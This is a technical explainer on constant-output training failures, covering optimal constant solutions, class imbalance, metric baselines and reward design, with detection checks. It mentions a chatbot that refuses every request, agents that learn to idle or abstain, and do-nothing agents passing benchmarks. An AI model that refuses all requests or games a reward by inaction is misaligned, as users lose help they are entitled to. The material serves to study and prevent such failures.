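# Degenerate constant-output solutions and how to detect them during training

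## What a constant-output solution is and why training finds one

Machine-learning systems sometimes learn during training to give the same output for every input. For example, a disease classifier might answer "negative" for every patient, or a chatbot might refuse every request, even harmless ones. A software agent that loses points for each mistake might take no action at all.

Such a system can still score well. If one patient in a hundred is ill, a classifier that always answers "negative" is 99% accurate, even though its answer doesn't depend on the patient.

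A constant-output solution is a trained system whose output is the same, or nearly the same, for every input. Collapse means that the outputs depended on the input earlier in training and later stopped doing so. A network can also start out constant and stay that way, which is a different fault with different causes.

### Degrees of constancy

In the simplest case, the model outputs exactly the same number for every input. The classifier gives every patient a 10% probability of illness, so no threshold can separate the sick from the healthy.

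Often the network's scores still vary and only its decisions are constant. One patient scores 2% and another 31%, but both fall below the 50% cut-off, so the network labels both "negative". Such a network has learned something, and moving the cut-off may make its decisions reflect that.

Systems that write text can have a version of this problem that is harder to spot, where the wording varies but independently of the request. For example, a chatbot might answer every request with a refusal drawn at random from fifty phrasings. The probability of an output given the input, p(output | input), then equals p(output) for every input.

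### The best output that ignores the input

Some constants score better than others. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, introduced the name optimal constant solution for the best of them. Take N training examples with correct outputs y₁ to y_N, and a loss L, the penalty that training tries to reduce. The optimal constant solution is the value c that minimises

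(1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ).

The inputs appear nowhere in this expression. What c turns out to be depends on the labels and on the loss.

With squared error, L = (c − y)². The derivative of the average loss with respect to c is 2(c − ȳ), where ȳ is the mean of the correct outputs. This derivative is zero at c = ȳ, so the best constant is the mean, and the average loss there is the variance of the correct outputs.

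With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, the output is a list of probabilities q, one per class, and the penalty is −log of the probability on the correct class. Write π for the base rates, the share of cases in each class. A constant output then has average loss

−Σ πₖ log qₖ = H(π) + KL(π‖q).

H(π) is the entropy of the base rates, so it depends only on the data. KL(π‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between π and q. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best constant output is therefore q = π, which predicts the base rates for every input and has a loss of H(π).

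If πₖ is the fraction of cases in class k, a system that always predicts class k has an error rate of 1 − πₖ. The constant prediction with the lowest error rate is therefore the majority class.

Suppose 10 of 100 patients are ill, and a classifier gives all 100 the same probability of illness and labels a patient positive if that probability is above 50%. Entropy-type losses here are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

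| Probability given to everyone | Squared error | Cross-entropy (nats) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.098 | 0.470 | 10% |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.325 | 10% |
| 0.40 | 0.180 | 0.551 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.730 | 2.083 | 90% |

Squared error and cross-entropy are both lowest at 0.10. Error rate is the same for the first three rows, since each of them produces "negative" for everyone. So an all-negative classifier hasn't necessarily learned anything false. Its 10% is the correct rate for the population, and the 50% cut-off turns it into "negative" for each patient.

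### Why networks reach it early

Even a network with ample capacity for a task tends to learn the optimal constant solution before solving it. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) proved this for a simple class of networks, observed it in larger ones, and found signs of it in people, in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*.

The easiest part of the argument concerns bias terms. A bias term is a learnable number that a layer adds to its result regardless of the input. Weights usually start near zero, so at first the network's output is almost entirely the bias in its last layer. Under squared error, gradient descent moves that bias b at a rate proportional to ȳ − b, which gives

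b(t) = ȳ (1 − e^(−t/τ)),

where the learning rate determines the time constant τ. The bias heads for the mean output from the very first step. The weights cannot keep pace. In a two-layer network the gradient for each layer contains the other layer's weights as a factor, so while both are tiny, both barely move.

Taking away the last-layer bias slows this down without abolishing it, and to see why one has to look at the order in which weights learn. Rubruck and colleagues worked with deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix of weights and then another, with nothing nonlinear in between. Learning in such a network depends on the correlation matrix between inputs and outputs. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits that matrix into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its singular value s measures how strongly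 the two go together. During training the strength of each mode follows an S-shaped curve of its own:

a(t) = (s/d) / (1 − (1 − s/(d·a₀)) e^(−2st/τ)).

A mode reaches half its final strength after a time of roughly (τ/2s) · ln(s/(d·a₀)), where a₀ is its small initial strength and d is the weight of the input pattern in the data. A mode with twice the singular value s takes about half as long, ignoring the change in the logarithm, so the network learns its modes in order of singular value, largest first.

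A bias in the input layer is equivalent to an extra input feature that equals 1 for every example. Because all examples share that feature, the output pattern that goes with it is the average output, ȳ. Rubruck and colleagues proved that this constant mode has the largest singular value if the all-ones pattern is an eigenvector of both similarity matrices (how alike each pair of inputs is, and how alike each pair of outputs is) and the matrices' entries are positive. The network learns that mode first, so its early output is proportional to ȳ for every input. This happens even if the bias starts at exactly zero, as long as the architecture can learn one.

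Every training example contributes to each update. The parts of these contributions that fit what the examples have in common add up, while the parts that fit their differences partly cancel.

### What the experiments found

The proof assumes linear layers and fairly symmetrical data, so the evidence for ordinary networks comes from experiments. Rubruck and colleagues used a task in which each of eight inputs has several labels arranged in a hierarchy. Labels near the top belong to more inputs than those near the bottom, so the average answer is uneven across labels and easy to recognise. They looked for three signatures.

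- **Indifference.** The outputs move away from their starting values, but by the same amount for every input.
- **Performance.** The network's correct-rejection score, which measures how far it keeps absent labels switched off, approaches the value that the optimal constant solution would earn, separately at each level of the hierarchy.
- **Alignment.** The distance between the average output and the optimal constant solution falls almost to zero, then grows again as real learning begins.

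Linear networks with bias terms showed all of this, and so did convolutional networks (the standard design for images) learning the same hierarchy over handwritten digits. Linear networks without bias terms also learned the task but skipped the constant phase. The phase also appeared with small colour photographs, with a two-digit problem where one class was twice as common as the other, and with a face dataset whose 40 attribute labels naturally differ in frequency. In the last two cases, training with either squared error or cross-entropy led to the constant.

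Convolutional networks without any bias terms still drifted to the constant output on ordinary digit images. When Rubruck and colleagues copied each digit class into its own separate region of a larger image, so that images of different classes had no active pixels in common, the drift disappeared. Ordinary images resemble one another enough for the shared part to act as a bias. Most natural datasets have this property, so deleting bias terms will rarely prevent the drift.

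The human experiment presented the hierarchy as a game about planets and plants. Ten people trained for about an hour a day over three days, learning which three plants go with each of eight planets, with full feedback after every attempt. Early on they chose the most widely shared plants too often, and their correct-rejection score for those plants dipped, as it did in the networks. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly and showed the same pattern. This is weaker evidence than the network results. The dip shows that people relied on common answers before they knew the right ones, but it doesn't show that they ignored the planet altogether. The researchers also say they cannot tell whether the cause in people is the learner or the resemblance between stimuli.

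*From simple to complex* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment from the same laboratory, in which 87 people and a set of small networks learned to sort cartoon bees by three features. Both first mastered the bees that a single-feature rule sorts correctly, and only later the exceptions. A constant output is the simplest rule because it uses no features, so it fits one step before the single-feature rule in the same progression.

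### The same phase in language models

Work from 2025 and 2026 has found similar phases in transformers. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) provides the cleanest measurement, using a lookup task in which a six-character string has K possible answers and a two-character selector determines the right one. A model that ignores the selector can do no better than assign equal probability to all K answers, which gives a loss of log K, or about 3.0 nats when K is 20.

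A small transformer (about 600,000 parameters) reached that loss within a few hundred steps and stayed there for thousands. For values of K from 3 to 36, the plateau loss was 1.01 times log K, with a spread of 0.02. The loss then dropped sharply to near zero. Halfway through the plateau, the model had solved none of 200 sampled strings; later it solved nearly all of them at about the same time. During the plateau, the output still depended on the string but did not vary with the part of the input that determined the answer, which is also common in practical failures.

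Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found the same sequence with text. They trained a 44-million-parameter model on invented biographies. It quickly learned how common each birthplace, employer and university was. Its loss then plateaued at the entropy of those frequencies, H(π) in the derivation above, before it began to learn which attributes belonged to which person. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

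Zucchet and colleagues also tested a possible cause of the plateau. A transformer uses attention to select which earlier words to draw on. Until attention connects a person's name to the blank that needs filling, the error signal is spread over words that cannot help. When the researchers supplied attention patterns from a model that had already finished the task, the plateau vanished. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that answers within one sentence template clustered together during the plateau, which suggests that the model was responding to the phrasing of the sentence and hardly at all to the person in it.

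For a language model, the closest thing to an optimal constant solution is to predict words according to their overall frequencies, regardless of context. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training dynamics, cites evidence that predictions correlate with these frequencies very early in training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes the next stage, in which predictions track the frequencies of word pairs and then of longer sequences.

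Early in training, a model can also repeat the same symbol within a single output. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained one-layer transformers to compute running sums and found that within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of output symbols matched the symbol after them. The internal representations at different positions had become nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. They then checked early versions of real language models. In several Pythia models, the similarity started between 0.4 and 0.65 and jumped above 0.9 within a few steps, and many prompts produced only a repeated token such as a line break. In OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, the similarity was 0.93 at step 150 and had fallen to 0.43 by step 600. These figures compare positions within one output, so they do not by themselves show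 that different prompts got the same answer, although the repeated line breaks across many prompts come close to showing it.

### Constant outputs before any training

A network can also favour one class before training begins. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) shows mathematically that the structure of an untrained network can lead it to assign all inputs to the same class. As data pass through the layers, their representations drift away from the centre of the space, while the boundary between classes still runs near the centre, so the whole dataset ends up on one side of the boundary.

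The optimal constant solution depends on the labels, but the initial guess depends on the random starting weights, so the class it favours changes from one random seed to the next. The two are easy to tell apart by rerunning the first few steps with another seed and checking whether the favoured class stays the same. A favoured class unrelated to the base rates also points to initialisation.

Design choices affect how strong this initial bias is. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues, 2025) reports that placing normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, after the activation function gave roughly even initial guesses, while placing them before it often kept or strengthened the bias. In some architectures the bias fades during early training, but the gap in accuracy between classes can persist well into that period even when the data are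 balanced. *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) reports that two losses designed to tolerate wrong labels can fail to guide training when the initial guess is strongly one-sided.

### When the constant phase becomes a failure

A constant phase near the start of training is therefore normal, and identical outputs after a few hundred steps are a failure only if they persist. This early phase is not a collapse, because the outputs did not depend on the input before it.

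There is no general rule for how long a plateau is too long. In Sahasrabudhe's lookup task, the plateau lasted about 1,600 steps with 10,000 examples and about 3,950 with 20,000, whatever the value of K. Over a wider range of dataset sizes, its length grew slightly faster than the dataset. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened the plateau from 2,100 steps to 7,550, and at 0.005 the model never converged. This suggests that raising the learning rate to end a plateau would prolong it instead. These results come from one small model and mostly single runs, and repeated runs varied widely between seeds, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

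The shape of the loss surface helps explain the wait. The plateau in that experiment was a saddle, where the loss curves upward in most directions and slopes down in a few. The way down was hundreds of times shallower than the steepest curvature around it. A run can still escape such a plateau, and Sahasrabudhe found that the selector had begun to influence the output before the loss moved, on average about halfway through the wait. Linear networks given the same task never left the plateau, because they cannot represent how string and selector combine.

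A network can keep producing a constant output because a way out is hard for training to find, or because there is no way out. The constant can also be the best available answer, either because the inputs carry no usable information or because the loss or reward favors it. More training will fix the problem only when a way out exists but is hard to find.

Even after a network has left the constant-output phase, its predictions can move back towards the optimal constant solution as inputs become less like the training data. Kang and colleagues found this across eight datasets of images and text and three loss functions. Unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the accumulated bias terms dominate the output, and those terms approximate the optimal constant. However, predictions moved further from the constant for images that an attacker had altered to fool the network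 and for photographs of faces with one kind of added noise.

Kang and colleagues also used this effect to make networks abstain when they fall back on a constant output. They trained networks to predict a reward of +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5, so the best constant choice is to abstain. Rewards like these can also lead a network to abstain when its designer did not intend it to.

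### The reinforcement-learning background

Chatbots and agents get much of their later training from reinforcement learning, which uses scores instead of correct answers. The system samples an answer or action, and a reward R measures how good it was. The policy, π(a|x), gives the probability of each answer a for each input x, and training adjusts the policy to increase its average reward.

The usual tool is the policy gradient. It changes the system's parameters in the direction

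average of [ A · ∇ log π(a|x) ],

where ∇ log π(a|x) is the change that would make the sampled answer more likely. The advantage A says how much better that answer's reward is than that of the answers it is compared with. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

If nothing limits this, the policy can move far from the model it started as. Many set-ups therefore subtract a KL penalty, β · KL(π‖π_ref), from the objective. The penalty grows as the policy π moves away from a reference model π_ref, which is normally the starting model. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength.

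Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used way of computing the advantage. For each prompt it samples a group of G answers and compares them with one another. The formula, as *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (2025) sets it out, is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the standard deviation for rewards of 0 and 1 as √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. Here it is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages would be +0.75 and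 −0.25. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the missing division as the only difference between the two methods' advantages.

If all eight answers in a group earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero, so every advantage is zero too. Such a group is called degenerate, whether the answers are all incorrect or all correct. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) works through the case where they are all correct.

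In reinforcement learning, the optimal constant solution is the single answer with the highest average reward over all inputs. If an agent is penalized for every mistake but not for waiting, that answer may well be to wait. Escaping a constant solution is harder than in supervised training, where the labels keep supplying an error signal even when every output is the same. If a policy always gives the same answer to a prompt, all the rewards in that prompt's group are equal, so the reward part of the GRPO update is zero, and only the KL term, if there is one, still moves the policy away from that answer.

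## Working out in advance what a constant output would score

A constant-output solution is easiest to deal with before training starts, because once a policy gives only one answer, the reward can no longer change it. The first step is to calculate what each constant output the system might plausibly settle on would score on the training loss, each metric and the reward. For a classifier, the candidates are each class and the base-rate forecast. A chatbot could settle on a stock refusal, an "I don't know" or an empty reply. An agent could settle on a null action, meaning one that leaves the task unchanged, such as waiting.

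Random guessing also ignores the input, so it belongs among the candidates. A "Dutch Draw" classifier labels a random subset of some fixed size positive and the rest negative. Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023), in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification*, proved that no classifier that ignores its input has a better expected score on a shuffled test set than the best Dutch Draw, for any metric that doesn't depend on the order of the cases. Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, worked out the best subset size for most common metrics. It is usually all of the cases or none of them, give or take one, or else the size makes no difference.

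### Metrics computed from decisions

Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients are ill, a base rate of 1%. For comparison with a constant output, a competent classifier might find 90 of the ill patients and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones. The usual metrics for yes-or-no decisions are all calculated from four counts: true positives (TP, ill and flagged), false positives (FP, healthy and flagged), false negatives (FN, ill and missed) and true negatives (TN, healthy and not flagged).

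| Metric | Definition | Always "negative" | Always "positive" | Competent classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Specificity (recall of the negatives) | TN / (TN + FP) | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0/0 | 0.01 | 0.154 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 | 0.020 | 0.263 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.925 |
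| Geometric mean | √(recall × specificity) | 0 | 0 | 0.925 |
| Matthews correlation | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)) | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0.360 |

The classifier that always answers "negative" has higher accuracy than the competent one. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, recommend precision as the metric for detecting this failure. Low precision can identify a classifier that raises too many false alarms, but this one raises no alarms, so its precision is 0/0, which is undefined.

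The reported score depends on how the evaluation code handles that 0/0. If it skips undefined batches, the average covers only the batches where the model flagged somebody, and a half-collapsed model can appear to perform well. Pries and colleagues replace an undefined value with the worst value the metric can take, so that no classifier gains by making a metric undefined. Recall is also undefined when the evaluation set contains no ill patients, which can happen if the set is small. With 200 randomly chosen cases at a 1% base rate, the chance is 13%.

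Balanced accuracy fixes the problem with accuracy, because an all-negative classifier gets only 50% however rare the positives are (Gittlin, 2025, *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation*). But a coin flip also gets 50%, so balanced accuracy can't distinguish constant output from random guessing. *CARE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,000 intensive-care cases, half of them positive. A cut-down version of its system had a recall of 0.988 and a specificity of 0.002, so it answered "positive" almost every time. Its balanced accuracy was 0.495. A majority vote of three models had a recall of 0.43, a specificity of 0.56 and a balanced accuracy of 0.494. Neither system was useful, but the geometric mean of recall and specificity separates them, at 0.04 for the near-constant system and 0.49 for the vote. A geometric mean near zero suggests one-sided output. Random labelling gets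 about 0.5, so a model has to score above that to show any skill.

The Matthews correlation measures how closely predictions and labels vary together. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) cites studies that prefer it to accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1 because it uses all four counts. A constant prediction doesn't vary, so the formula gives 0/0. *A unifying view for performance measures in multi-class prediction* (2010) follows the usual convention of setting the value to zero, the same as for random guessing. The correlation is also unstable when predictions are nearly constant. Liu and colleagues' near-constant system labelled seven patients negative, six of them wrongly, and had a Matthews correlation of −0.06. If six of the seven had been right, it would have been +0.06.

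### F1 and the always-positive classifier

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and people often recommend it for rare classes. Always answering "positive" gives a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

A classifier that always predicts the positive class has an F1 of 0.02 at a base rate of 1%, which is obviously poor. At a base rate of 60% its F1 is 0.75, which many readers would take for the score of a decent model. F1 also depends on which class is called positive. If "healthy" is the positive class in the worked example, a classifier that calls everyone healthy gets an F1 of 0.995. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, is only 0.497.

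Tuning the cut-off for F1 makes things worse, because it turns a collapsed model from an all-negative classifier into an all-positive one and raises the metric. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) considered a classifier that gives every case the same score. If a of the n cases are positive and the classifier labels c cases positive, its expected F1 is 2cp/(a + c), where p = a/n. This grows with c, so labelling everything positive is best, whatever the base rate. They also showed that for well-calibrated probabilities the best cut-off is half the best achievable F1. Here that is 0.0099, just below the constant forecast of 0.01, so every case is labelled positive.

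Real models sometimes score below this baseline. Van de Bijl and colleagues trained five standard algorithms with default settings on a heart-disease dataset where 139 of 303 patients were ill. Always answering "positive" gives an F1 of 0.629, and both the decision tree and the nearest-neighbour classifier scored lower. The test set was a tenth of the data, about 30 patients, so this is weak evidence against those two methods, but it is still a good reason to print the baseline next to the score.

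### Metrics computed from scores and probabilities

The metrics so far depend on a cut-off. Others use the model's scores directly, and for these the constant output to check is the same score for all 10,000 patients.

The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate (the share of healthy patients flagged) as the cut-off changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. If every patient gets the same score, every pair is a tie, so the area is 0.5 at any base rate.

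Average precision summarises precision across cut-offs. For each ill patient, it takes the share of people who are ill among everyone who scored at least as high, then averages these shares over the ill patients. *Stochastic Optimization of Areas Under Precision-Recall Curves with Provable Convergence* (2021) gives this formula. A constant score puts all 10,000 patients in every group, so each share is 100/10,000 and the average precision is 0.01. Random scores do equally well on average, as *Match Cutting* (2022) confirmed by simulation at base rates of 20% and 80%.

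Two coding choices can make this baseline wrong. Some code computes the area under the precision-recall curve by joining its points with straight lines, which *Inherent Limits on Topology-Based Link Prediction* (2023) describes as popular but incorrect. A constant score yields a single real point, with recall 1 and precision 0.01. If the software adds a conventional starting point with recall 0 and precision 1, the area under the line between them is 0.505, about fifty times the right answer. Code that breaks ties by row order can produce an even larger error. If the file lists the ill patients first, a constant score gets a perfect 1. Testing the evaluation code on a column of identical scores before using it on a model reveals both bugs.

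For probability forecasts, the best constant is the base rate, p = 0.01. Its cross-entropy is the entropy of the base rate, −0.01 ln 0.01 − 0.99 ln 0.99 = 0.056 nats. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy), and for this constant it equals p(1 − p) = 0.0099. Both scores look excellent compared with the 0.693 and 0.25 that a forecast of 0.5 for everyone would get. A model with a Brier score of 0.008 has removed only 19% of the constant's error, and that percentage is more useful to report than the raw score.

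Reweighting changes these baselines. If the loss gives the two classes equal total weight, the best constant output becomes 0.5, which has a cross-entropy of 0.693 nats and a Brier score of 0.25. The 0.25 baseline is the right comparison for a balanced Brier score such as the one in *meval* (2025), a toolbox for evaluating models.

### Which metrics to log

Logging the share of cases labelled positive and the recall of each class helps catch one-sided decisions. If a single number is needed, the geometric mean of the recalls can be used. All of these measures depend on the cut-off, so they don't show whether the scores behind those decisions are still informative.

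The ROC area shows whether the scores still separate the classes. If it is well above 0.5 while the geometric mean is zero, the cut-off is wrong and the model may be fine. However, the ROC area reveals little about false alarms when the base rate is low. The competent classifier in the example flags only 5% of healthy patients, yet 495 of its 585 alarms are false. Average precision reflects these false alarms, but its baseline is the base rate, so values from datasets with different base rates aren't comparable.

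Cross-entropy is easy to log on every step because training already computes it. With rare classes, though, a perfect model scores only 0.056 nats better than the constant, so on an axis that starts at 0.7, a plateau at the constant looks like success. A horizontal line at the constant's value makes such a plateau easy to recognize. Accuracy and F1 are also worth logging for readers who expect them, alongside the constant's scores on the same data.

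### The same sum for a reward

For a reward, the check compares the average that each constant policy earns over the inputs with the averages for a competent policy and for the model about to enter training. If a constant policy scores above the starting model, the reward is unsafe, even when a competent policy would score higher still. Training improves the policy in small steps from its starting point, and ignoring the input may be the nearest improvement. The run won't necessarily collapse, since it may find a better way to raise the reward first.

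Suppose the reward in the worked example is +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. Always answering "negative" earns 0.99 − 0.01 = +0.98. The competent classifier is right in 94.95% of cases and earns +0.90, so the constant output scores higher than the model the designer wants. If the reward is multiplied by 99 for ill patients, both constant outputs score exactly 0 and the competent classifier scores +1.68.

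*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) reports a run where this sum would have shown the risk in advance. A 4-billion-parameter language model learned to predict hospital readmissions from clinical text, using GRPO and the same +1/−1 reward. The readmission rate was 22%, so always predicting "no readmission" earns 0.78 − 0.22 = +0.56. The starting model's macro-F1 of 0.620 and balanced accuracy of 0.623 together imply an accuracy of about 73% and an average reward of about +0.47, which is lower than the reward for the constant prediction.

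Trained without class balancing, the model predicted readmission in only 6% of cases, and its macro-F1 fell to 0.586. The score for how well the evidence supported its explanations rose from 0.057 to 0.080, because negative answers are easier to support. With equal numbers drawn from each class, the model did not collapse, and its macro-F1 rose to 0.652. On balanced batches, a constant output earns 0 and the starting model earns about +0.25.

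For agents, the comparison is usually between acting and staying put. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) sets out a way to do this with three outcomes: a successful trip, a crash and a car that never leaves its parking space. Acting and idling are equally good when the probability of success is

p* = (G_idle − G_crash) / (G_success − G_crash),

where G is the total reward for each outcome. With +10 for success, −90 for a crash and 0 for idling, p* is 0.9. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time averages 7 − 27 = −20, so it would do better to stay parked.

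Cutting the crash penalty to −10 lowers p* to 0.5 and makes driving worthwhile for this agent, but a car that crashes on four trips in ten then scores higher than one that stays parked. Published rewards also tend to penalize crashes too lightly. Of the nine that the paper could evaluate, seven scored a drive that ends in a crash halfway above not setting out. The paper suggests starting from a better policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

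The calculation has to cover a whole episode, because small rewards, such as a bonus for each step survived, add up. If a reward function gives +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, always abstaining earns 0, and a model that starts with a negative average reward is at risk of learning to always abstain. When the reward comes from a learned grader instead of a formula, one can submit the same reply to a few hundred prompts and average the grades. Benchmarks need the same check, since an agent that does nothing can pass some of them.

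A constant output sometimes scores best because it is the best policy. Bulgakov and Turchin compare a classifier with taking no preventive action. The classifier saves a share R(e − k/Pr) of the cost, where R is recall, Pr is precision, e is the chance that an intervention works, and k is the cost of an intervention divided by the cost of the event. Treating everyone gives R = 1 and Pr = p, the base rate. If interventions work half the time and each costs 0.5% as much as the event, treating everyone in the worked example saves nothing, while the competent classifier saves 42%. If each costs 0.05% as much, treating everyone saves 45.0% and the classifier saves 44.7%, so there is no reason to deploy the classifier.

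Readers can use the table below for their own task and delete any rows that don't apply. If a constant output beats the starting model in the last column, the reward or the data needs to change before training begins.

| Policy | Training loss | Main metric | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common class or answer | | | |
| Always the rare class | | | |
| Base rates as the forecast for every input | | | |
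| Random labels at the base rates | | | |
| Always abstain or refuse | | | |
| Null action at every step | | | |
| Starting model | | | |
| Competent model | | | |

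## Training a classifier when one class is rare

When one class is much rarer than another, a classifier usually learns first to never predict the rare class. Whether it then learns to distinguish the classes depends on how the loss combines errors on the two classes and how strongly training penalises large weights. A classifier that has learned to distinguish them can still give every input the same label, because a 50% cut-off is often too high for the rare class's predicted probability to reach.

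### How common examples outweigh rare ones

Each training step follows the sum of the gradients of many examples. Suppose 1% of patients are ill and the network starts by giving everyone a probability of 0.5. Under cross-entropy, each example pushes on the network's raw score (the number that a final function turns into a probability) by its label minus the probability. For every 100 patients, the 99 healthy ones push the score down by 49.5 in total, and the ill one pushes it up by 0.5. The score falls until the pushes balance, when the output is the base rate of 0.01.

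On the way there, the average loss drops, but the loss on the ill patients rises from 0.693 to 4.605 nats.

Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, call this the minority initial drop and worked out when it happens. A small step is sure to lower the loss on the rare class only if

1 + C · cos α > 0,

where α is the angle between the two classes' gradients and C is the length of the common class's gradient divided by that of the rare class's. If the lengths are equal, any angle short of 180° will do. If C is 60, the angle has to be below about 91°, so even a slight conflict between the classes makes the loss on the rare class rise.

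In one experiment with 60 common examples for every rare one, recall on the common class went to 1 and recall on the rare class fell to 0 within the first epoch (one pass through the data). A second version rescaled the two classes' gradients to the same length before adding them. After about 200 epochs, it had passed the best result that ordinary training reached in 3,500. At about 200 epochs, ordinary training had not yet begun to learn the rare class.

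That experiment used the whole dataset for every step. Most training uses mini-batches, which are small random samples of the data, and rescaling alone did not prevent the drop with mini-batches. When the class ratio is 60 to 1, a batch of 122 examples contains about two rare ones, and a gradient averaged over two examples points in a largely random direction. Filling every batch with equal numbers from each class prevented the drop in all of Francazi and colleagues' experiments.

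The drop is temporary, and its length is expected to grow with the imbalance ratio, the number of common examples per rare one. A run that stops too soon therefore produces a classifier that labels everything negative, which more training might have fixed. The quantity that matters, C, roughly follows the imbalance ratio at the start but not later, and a class that is hard to learn can upset the balance even if it isn't rare. Logging the loss for each class separately shows the drop.

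### When rare classes merge

When a dataset has several rare classes, a classifier can become unable to tell them apart, and more training does not fix this. The classifier's last layer holds one list of weights per class, and it scores a class by combining those weights with the features from the earlier layers. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) found that the weights of the rare classes become identical once the imbalance ratio passes a finite threshold, an effect they named minority collapse. The network then gives all the rare classes equal probability, whatever the input.

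Researchers used a simplified model, which treats the features of each example as free numbers with a limit on their size, to predict that a classifier's weights for the rare classes merge when the imbalance is large enough. They then found this merging in image networks trained for 350 epochs with a standard amount of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With seven common and three rare classes, the rare classes' weights in one of the networks merged completely only when each common class had 3,000 times as many examples as each rare class on clothing images, and 5,000 times as many on small colour photographs. Those ratios leave two examples and one example per rare class, respectively, so complete merging can require extreme imbalance. Below those ratios, the rare classes' weights were already closer together than those of the common classes.

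Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, derived an exact threshold for a similar model whose features cannot be negative. Their objective is the average cross-entropy plus two penalties, λ_W/2 times the summed squares of the last-layer weights and λ_H/2 times the summed squares of the features. With N training examples, K classes and nₖ examples in class k, the class merges with any others below the threshold if

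nₖ ≤ N² · K/(K − 1) · λ_W · λ_H.

Let t be the strength of the rare class's features multiplied by the strength of the weights that respond to them. For small t, separating the class from the rest lowers the cross-entropy by (nₖ/N) · ((K − 1)/K) · t and adds a penalty of at least √(λ_W · λ_H · nₖ · (K − 1)/K) · t. As nₖ falls, the benefit shrinks in proportion to nₖ but the minimum penalty shrinks only in proportion to √nₖ, so for a small enough class the penalty is larger. Setting the two equal gives the threshold.

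With 30,000 examples, ten classes and both penalties at 0.0005, the threshold is 900,000,000 × 1.111 × 0.00000025 = 250 examples per class. If five common classes had 5,750 examples each and five rare ones had 250, the rare classes would be exactly at the threshold, with an imbalance ratio of only 23. Doubling the dataset raises the threshold to 1,000 but the rare classes to only 500, because the feature penalty is a sum over examples and the loss is an average. If the common classes also fall below the threshold, all the classes merge and the output is constant. With ten equal classes of 3,000, this happens when both penalties are above about 0.0017.

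An optimiser's weight-decay setting cannot be used directly in this formula, because weight decay acts on the weights of every layer, while λ_H acts directly on the last layer's features. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023) avoids this problem by turning weight decay off and penalising those features instead, and its experiments also show a sharp threshold. Dang and colleagues' main experiment with ten classes of photographs is weaker evidence for the threshold, because under their settings it falls at one to ten examples, and their smallest class had 1,000.

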